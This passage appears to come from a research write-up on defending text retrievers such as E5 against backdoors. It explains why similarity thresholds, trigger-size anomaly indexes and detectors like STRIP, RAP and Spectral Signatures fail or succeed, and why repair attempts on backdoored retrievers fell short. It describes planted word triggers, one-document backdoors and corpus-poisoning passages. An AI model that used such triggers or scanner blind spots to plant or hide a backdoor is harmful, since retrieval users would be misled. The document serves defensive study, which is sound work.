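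| Encoder | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Of those, rated similar by people | Rated similar, after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| BGE | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| E5 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| GTE | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, and E5 agreed best with the human ranking. But a cosine near 0.8 corresponded to an average human rating of 0.70 to 0.76 for the first three encoders in the table and only about 0.2 for E5 and GTE. A defender who applied a similarity threshold from all-mpnet to E5 would therefore find suspicious agreement even in pairs that people rate as dissimilar.

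In the Hugging Face discussion *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, GiliGold reports that an E5 model gave a similarity of 0.76 for "How are you feeling?" and a sentence about being born in Germany in 1933, and 0.79 for the words "armadillo" and "read". One of E5's developers replied that the scores lie between about 0.7 and 1.0 because the training used a temperature of 0.01.

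The InfoNCE loss shows how this could happen. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, trained E5 with batches of 32,768 pairs, so each question had 32,767 wrong passages. If all the wrong passages have the same similarity, and the right one is higher by a gap g, the right passage's share of the score is

1 / ( 1 + 32,767 · e^(−g/τ) )

For the right passage to get 99% of the score, the similarity gap has to be 0.75 at τ = 0.05 but only 0.15 at τ = 0.01. An encoder trained at the lower temperature can therefore leave unrelated texts at a similarity of 0.75 and matching ones at 0.90, because pushing them further apart would barely reduce the loss.

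This shows that a low temperature allows a narrow range of scores, but not that it always produces one. In *Effective Post-Training Embedding Compression via Temperature Control in Contrastive Training*, Dinu, Barrett and colleagues (2025) trained text encoders at temperatures from 0.04 to 0.4 and found no consistent relation between the temperature and how spread out the embeddings were. They also cite earlier work in which lower temperatures spread embeddings further apart. They could not train strong models below 0.04, so their results don't cover E5's setting. A defender should measure the similarity of unrelated texts in the suspect encoder, since the temperature alone won't predict it.

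### What a high baseline does to an agreement rule

DECREE looks for a change that raises the average similarity of its inputs above 0.99. In the clean image encoder that Feng and colleagues examined, unrelated images started at 0.22. By the geometry behind DECREE's formula, a typical image therefore starts about 62° from the average direction and has to end within about 6° of it. If unrelated texts start at 0.75, as GiliGold's sentences did, a typical text starts only 30° away. A clean text encoder may then need only a small change to pass 0.99, which makes it harder to distinguish from a backdoored one.

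A rule loose enough to flag the one-document backdoor described earlier, whose queries might agree at only 0.81, would also flag some of GiliGold's unrelated word pairs, which contain no trigger. A displacement threshold of 0.5 would miss nearly everything in E5, where swapping a sentence for an unrelated one gives a displacement of only about 0.25.

A defender can correct for part of this by measuring agreement from the encoder's own baseline. If r is the average similarity of unrelated texts and A is the agreement after adding the trigger, the share of the remaining distance that the trigger covers is

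(A − r) / (1 − r)

The rescaled score, (A − r)/(1 − r), is 0.987 when r = 0.22 and A = 0.99. When r = 0.75, the same A gives 0.96, and A would have to be about 0.997 for the score to reach 0.987. The rescaling requires only ordinary texts, but it doesn't show how high a clean encoder's score usually gets.

Calibration puts the scores of different encoders on one scale. Tacheny used 5,749 rated pairs to fit a separate curve for each encoder that converts its cosine similarities into human ratings. Because each curve always rises, the encoder still returns the same documents in the same order. The average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair fell from 0.181 to between 0.073 and 0.078, depending on the type of curve. Calibration could let a defender pool several kinds of clean encoder into one reference group, although Tacheny did not test it on backdoors.

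The choice of curve matters for a strict rule. The simplest one, an S-shaped curve, can't reach a score of 1 even for identical texts, so a threshold of 0.99 might be impossible to meet. Calibration also needs labels, in the form of human ratings, though one set of rated pairs works for every encoder. The ratings define the scale, and the calibrated scores no longer matched the human ones on two datasets that people had rated under different instructions.

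### The size of a text trigger

Neural Cleanse's comparison of trigger sizes hardly works for text. An attacker can use the smallest possible trigger, a single word, as Xu and colleagues did, but an ordinary word that happens to have a strong effect is just as small.

Tao, Wang and colleagues found such words in classifiers that nobody had tampered with (*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, 2022). In one model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, adding "tomatoes" changed the answer for 90% of the test reviews. Their examples of planted triggers for the same kind of task were phrases of six and eight words, so the clean model looks more suspicious than the backdoored ones if trigger size is the only measure.

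Measuring trigger size in words also breaks the anomaly index. Suppose one of ten document clusters requires a one-word trigger and the other nine require two words each. The median size is two words, and nine clusters match it, so the median distance from the median is zero and the index divides by zero. If five clusters require one word and five require two, every cluster is half a word from the median and none stands out.

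For these reasons, the text searches covered earlier fix the trigger's size and measure the strength of its effect. This removes the ties, but the defender still needs to know how strong an effect an ordinary word can have.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Tao and colleagues searched 56 models from the internet, including 40 image classifiers and 14 language models, for natural triggers, which are triggers that exist in normally trained models. They found 315, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 94% of 50,000 test images to the same class. The planted patch they show for comparison covered 4.6%.

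Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural triggers. This is partly reassuring, because many natural triggers would not set off a false alarm in a scanner like Neural Cleanse. But a scanner that is better at finding triggers will probably also raise more alarms on clean models.

Whether these alarms are false depends on what the defender wants to know. An attacker who discovers a natural trigger can use it just like a planted one, so Tao and colleagues treat both as vulnerabilities. They attribute natural triggers mainly to the make-up of the training data, and report that retraining removes the vulnerabilities they studied and lowers accuracy by less than 2%. But for a company deciding whether to trust a supplier, a natural trigger is a false alarm.

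Their definition of a trigger is hard to apply to a retriever because it requires that people still assign the input to its original class after someone adds the trigger. A negative film review is still negative with "tomatoes" at the end, but adding "tomatoes" to a search for "quick pasta recipes" changes the request, so a good retriever should return different documents. A defender therefore can't call a word a natural trigger just because it changes the results. The word would have to make unrelated searches return the same documents, or push out documents that still fit the search.

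There is less evidence on natural triggers in encoders than in classifiers. AMDET, the scanner for CLIP-like models, found backdoor-like features in OpenAI's original CLIP. Li and colleagues, who attacked a retriever of example code, report a related problem with KillBadCode, a scanner that flags unusual words in a collection of code and deletes the examples that contain them. It deleted 55% to 70% of their planted examples, but none of the words it flagged was the attacker's mark, and it flagged the same words in a collection with no planted code.

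### Points that are close to many queries

In a crowded embedding space, some positions are close to almost every query. If unrelated texts have an average similarity of r, a vector pointing in their average direction has an average similarity of √r to them. For r = 0.75, a passage embedded in that direction would score 0.87 for a typical query, while an ordinary unrelated passage would score 0.75. It would rank above all the unrelated passages, and a passage that answers the query would have to score more than 0.87 to outrank it.

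Real passages may never land at that point, but someone can write one to rank highly. Xu and colleagues mention attacks of this kind, which add text to the collection and don't require tampering with the retriever. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes one. These attacks suggest that clean retrievers have weak spots that a scanner could mistake for a backdoor.

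A scan that tests every document could flag a passage near the average direction because a small change to a query would bring it to the top. An agreement search could settle on the same region, since queries are easiest to gather there. The defender would then have found a real property of the encoder but no evidence that the supplier tampered with it. To distinguish such a property from a backdoor, the defender could repeat the scan on a clean encoder of the same type and check whether it leads to the same region, but this again requires a reference model.

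### Class statistics without classes

Two older defenses, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, use classes to group training examples rather than to list possible targets. Both examine the model's internal vectors for all the examples with the same label. Activation Clustering splits these vectors into two clusters and flags one that is unusually small. Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the vectors vary most and flags the examples that lie furthest along it.

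Grouping by label makes poisoned examples easier to see. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images in ten equal classes, and an attacker adds 500 images with the trigger, all labelled "truck". They make up 1% of the dataset but 9% of the images labelled "truck". Shifting the vectors of a fraction p of the examples by a distance d adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance in that direction. This increase is about eight times larger among the images labelled "truck" than in the whole dataset. These images also vary less in other ways, which makes the shift easier to detect.

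STRIP and RAP check one input at a time using the model's class predictions. STRIP blends the input with several clean ones. A clean input's predictions change from blend to blend, but a triggered input keeps producing the target label, so its predictions have low entropy (a measure of how spread out they are). RAP, which works on text, inserts a specially trained word that lowers the probability of the protected class for clean inputs but hardly changes it for triggered ones.

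Xu and colleagues adapted all four to retrievers:

- Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures treat the whole set of queries as a single class and use the query embeddings.
- STRIP joins the first half of a question to the second halves of eight others. It then measures the entropy of the identities of the returned documents.
- RAP inserts eight common words, such as "the" and "please", one at a time and measures how far the embedding moves on average. There is no specially trained word.

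They also added their own detector, top-k instability, which inserts the same eight words and measures how much the set of returned documents changes. If a query first returns documents A, B and C and then A, B and D, the two sets share two of four documents, so the change is 0.5.

The adapted STRIP and RAP turn each score into a version of Neural Cleanse's anomaly index, with other questions in place of other labels.

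The table shows how well each detector separated questions with the trigger "author" from the rest, before the attacker tried to hide the backdoor. The score is the average distance of the AUROC from 50, the same score used for the displacement search. For the one-document backdoor, the last column gives the average AUROC itself.

| Detector | No common target, distance from 50 | One existing document, distance from 50 | One existing document, average AUROC |
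|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 46.53 | 40.39 | 82.32 |
| Top-k instability | 44.63 | 33.95 | 16.05 |
| Activation Clustering | 41.22 | 35.29 | 68.14 |
| STRIP | 20.59 | 22.31 | 72.31 |
| RAP | 11.35 | 6.33 | 43.68 |

Spectral Signatures did best, beating the displacement searches on both backdoors. It doesn't require a reference model or knowledge of the trigger, but it does need queries that contain the trigger, so it can't show that a retriever is clean before anyone uses the retriever. Neither this result nor the displacement scores were compared with those of a clean retriever.

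Top-k instability had an AUROC of 16, which means that results usually changed less for questions with the trigger than for other questions. This makes sense for the one-document backdoor, because the target passage stays in the top three whatever word the detector inserts. A defender who expected a backdoor to make results unstable would have cleared almost every triggered question.

Activation Clustering has a similar weakness because it has to guess which of two groups is suspicious. Each run grouped 128 questions, and only about four contained the trigger, so the smaller group could easily be questions that share a topic. As with the displacement search, some runs ranked the questions the wrong way round. If those runs scored about as far below 50 as the others scored above it, they made up roughly a quarter of the total.

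STRIP has trouble with retrievers because they return several documents per question. Eight mixed questions with three documents each give 24 results, and if all are different, the entropy is 3.18. If the target passage appears every time and the other 16 results are all different, the entropy only drops to 2.48. In a classifier, getting the same prediction for all eight mixed questions would bring it to zero. The mixing also discards the second half of the question, which removes the trigger if it was there.

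The adapted RAP performed close to chance on both backdoors, possibly because common words like "the" move an embedding too little to show any difference. The original method's trained word was designed to avoid that problem. In Li and colleagues' tests on code, Activation Clustering found 55% to 75% of the planted code in a collection and Spectral Signatures found none, which is another reason for caution about those two methods.

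### What repair needs

The repair step in Neural Cleanse relies on each image's correct label. A retriever has no labels, but its training data contains an equivalent. Each query comes with a matching document, and that document is still the right answer after someone adds a meaningless trigger to the query. For a query x, its matching document d⁺ and a trigger t, the defender can lower

ℓ(x, d⁺) + γ · ℓ(x ⊕ t, d⁺)

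where ℓ is the ordinary InfoNCE loss and γ sets how much weight the triggered queries get. The first term preserves normal search and the second teaches the model to ignore the trigger. This is the same kind of training that produced the retriever, so the correct output is not the obstacle. The defender is missing t.

Xu and colleagues tried to repair backdoored E5 retrievers without knowing the trigger, using 27,500 clean pairs of queries and documents. One method trained the model further on the clean data. Another did the same after removing the 30% of weights closest to zero. In the other two, the defender planted a second backdoor and then removed it, hoping this would remove the attacker's backdoor too. The defender's backdoor led to a different wrong document for each query in one of these methods, and to the same document for every query in the other.

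The figures are F1 scores for the final answers. The last two methods started from a different backdoored retriever, so the table gives two starting points.

| Retriever | HotpotQA, clean | HotpotQA, triggered | TriviaQA, clean | TriviaQA, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First retriever, before repair | 54.0 | 25.6 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| Further training on clean data | 55.5 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 47.5 |
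| Removing small weights, then training | 54.2 | 25.5 | 71.7 | 47.6 |
| Second retriever, before repair | 57.0 | 28.1 | 71.2 | 48.7 |
| Planting and removing a backdoor, many documents | 53.6 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 47.7 |
| Planting and removing a backdoor, one document | 56.0 | 26.0 | 71.0 | 48.0 |

None of the methods worked, even though Xu and colleagues report each one at the training length that gave its best triggered score. Clean training ran for up to 30 epochs, and longer training did not consistently help. This is probably because clean queries provide no training signal to change how the model responds to the trigger.

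Planting a second backdoor and then removing it did not remove the attacker's backdoor. In the version with one document, that document outranked the correct one for 100% of the defender's triggered queries after planting and for 0% after removal. So the training formula above does remove a backdoor when the defender knows the trigger. The method was designed for image classifiers, and Xu and colleagues leave a version that works for retrieval to future work.

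### Repair with a recovered trigger

SSL-Cleanse searches for triggers before repairing the encoder. Zheng and colleagues use the triggers their cluster scan flagged to train a repaired copy of the suspect encoder, and keep the original fixed. They make two randomly altered versions of each image, as is common in contrastive training. The suspect encoder embeds the first version without a trigger. The copy embeds the second, to which they add a recovered trigger half the time. Training raises the similarity between the two embeddings.

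The correct output is therefore the suspect encoder's own embedding of the clean image. This works because a backdoored encoder behaves normally without the trigger, and it requires no labels or matching pairs. The method uses clusters only to find the trigger and to avoid giving an image the trigger that leads to its own cluster.

The table averages the results over three ways of training encoders. Accuracy is that of a classifier built on the encoder.

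| Training images and attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SSL-Backdoor | 42.8% | 0.9% | 83.1% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10, CTRL | 73.3% | 1.6% | 81.8% | 80.7% |
| ImageNet-100, SSL-Backdoor | 33.4% | 0.3% | 60.8% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet-100, CTRL | 41.9% | 0.3% | 52.3% | 50.9% |

The repair took about seven minutes and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also worked for classifiers on other tasks. For an encoder backdoored on CIFAR-10, it cut attack success on German traffic signs from 38.3% to 1.0%. Because the repair is quick and reduces accuracy only slightly, a defender could use it even on mildly suspicious encoders, and false alarms would matter less. But it doesn't help with the quarter of backdoored encoders that the scan passed as clean.

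A retriever's owner could apply this procedure to queries instead of images, though nobody has reported doing so. The scan would be the weaker part, because encoders trained for search may not form good clusters. Dinu and colleagues found that lowering the temperature improved retrieval but made clustering worse. The owner could also use the adjustable vector from a displacement search as the trigger, without first finding the word it stands for.

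The two kinds of correct output would have different effects when the trigger is an ordinary word, such as "author". Training the model to embed "author" plus a query the same way as the query alone teaches it to ignore the word, which would hurt questions about who wrote a book. Using matching documents as the correct output avoids some of this damage if the training data includes such questions, since the right document for "Who is the author of *Emma*?" still depends on the word.

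Repair can also make the existing index out of date. If the same encoder handles queries and documents, changing its weights changes the document embeddings, and the owner has to embed the whole collection again. Xu and colleagues re-embedded the collection for every version they tested.

After a repair, the owner still has to check whether it worked. An owner who knows the trigger can do this with a few hundred test queries. Otherwise they can only measure performance on clean queries, which can miss a failed repair. On HotpotQA, the first retriever scored between 54 and 56 both before and after its failed repairs.
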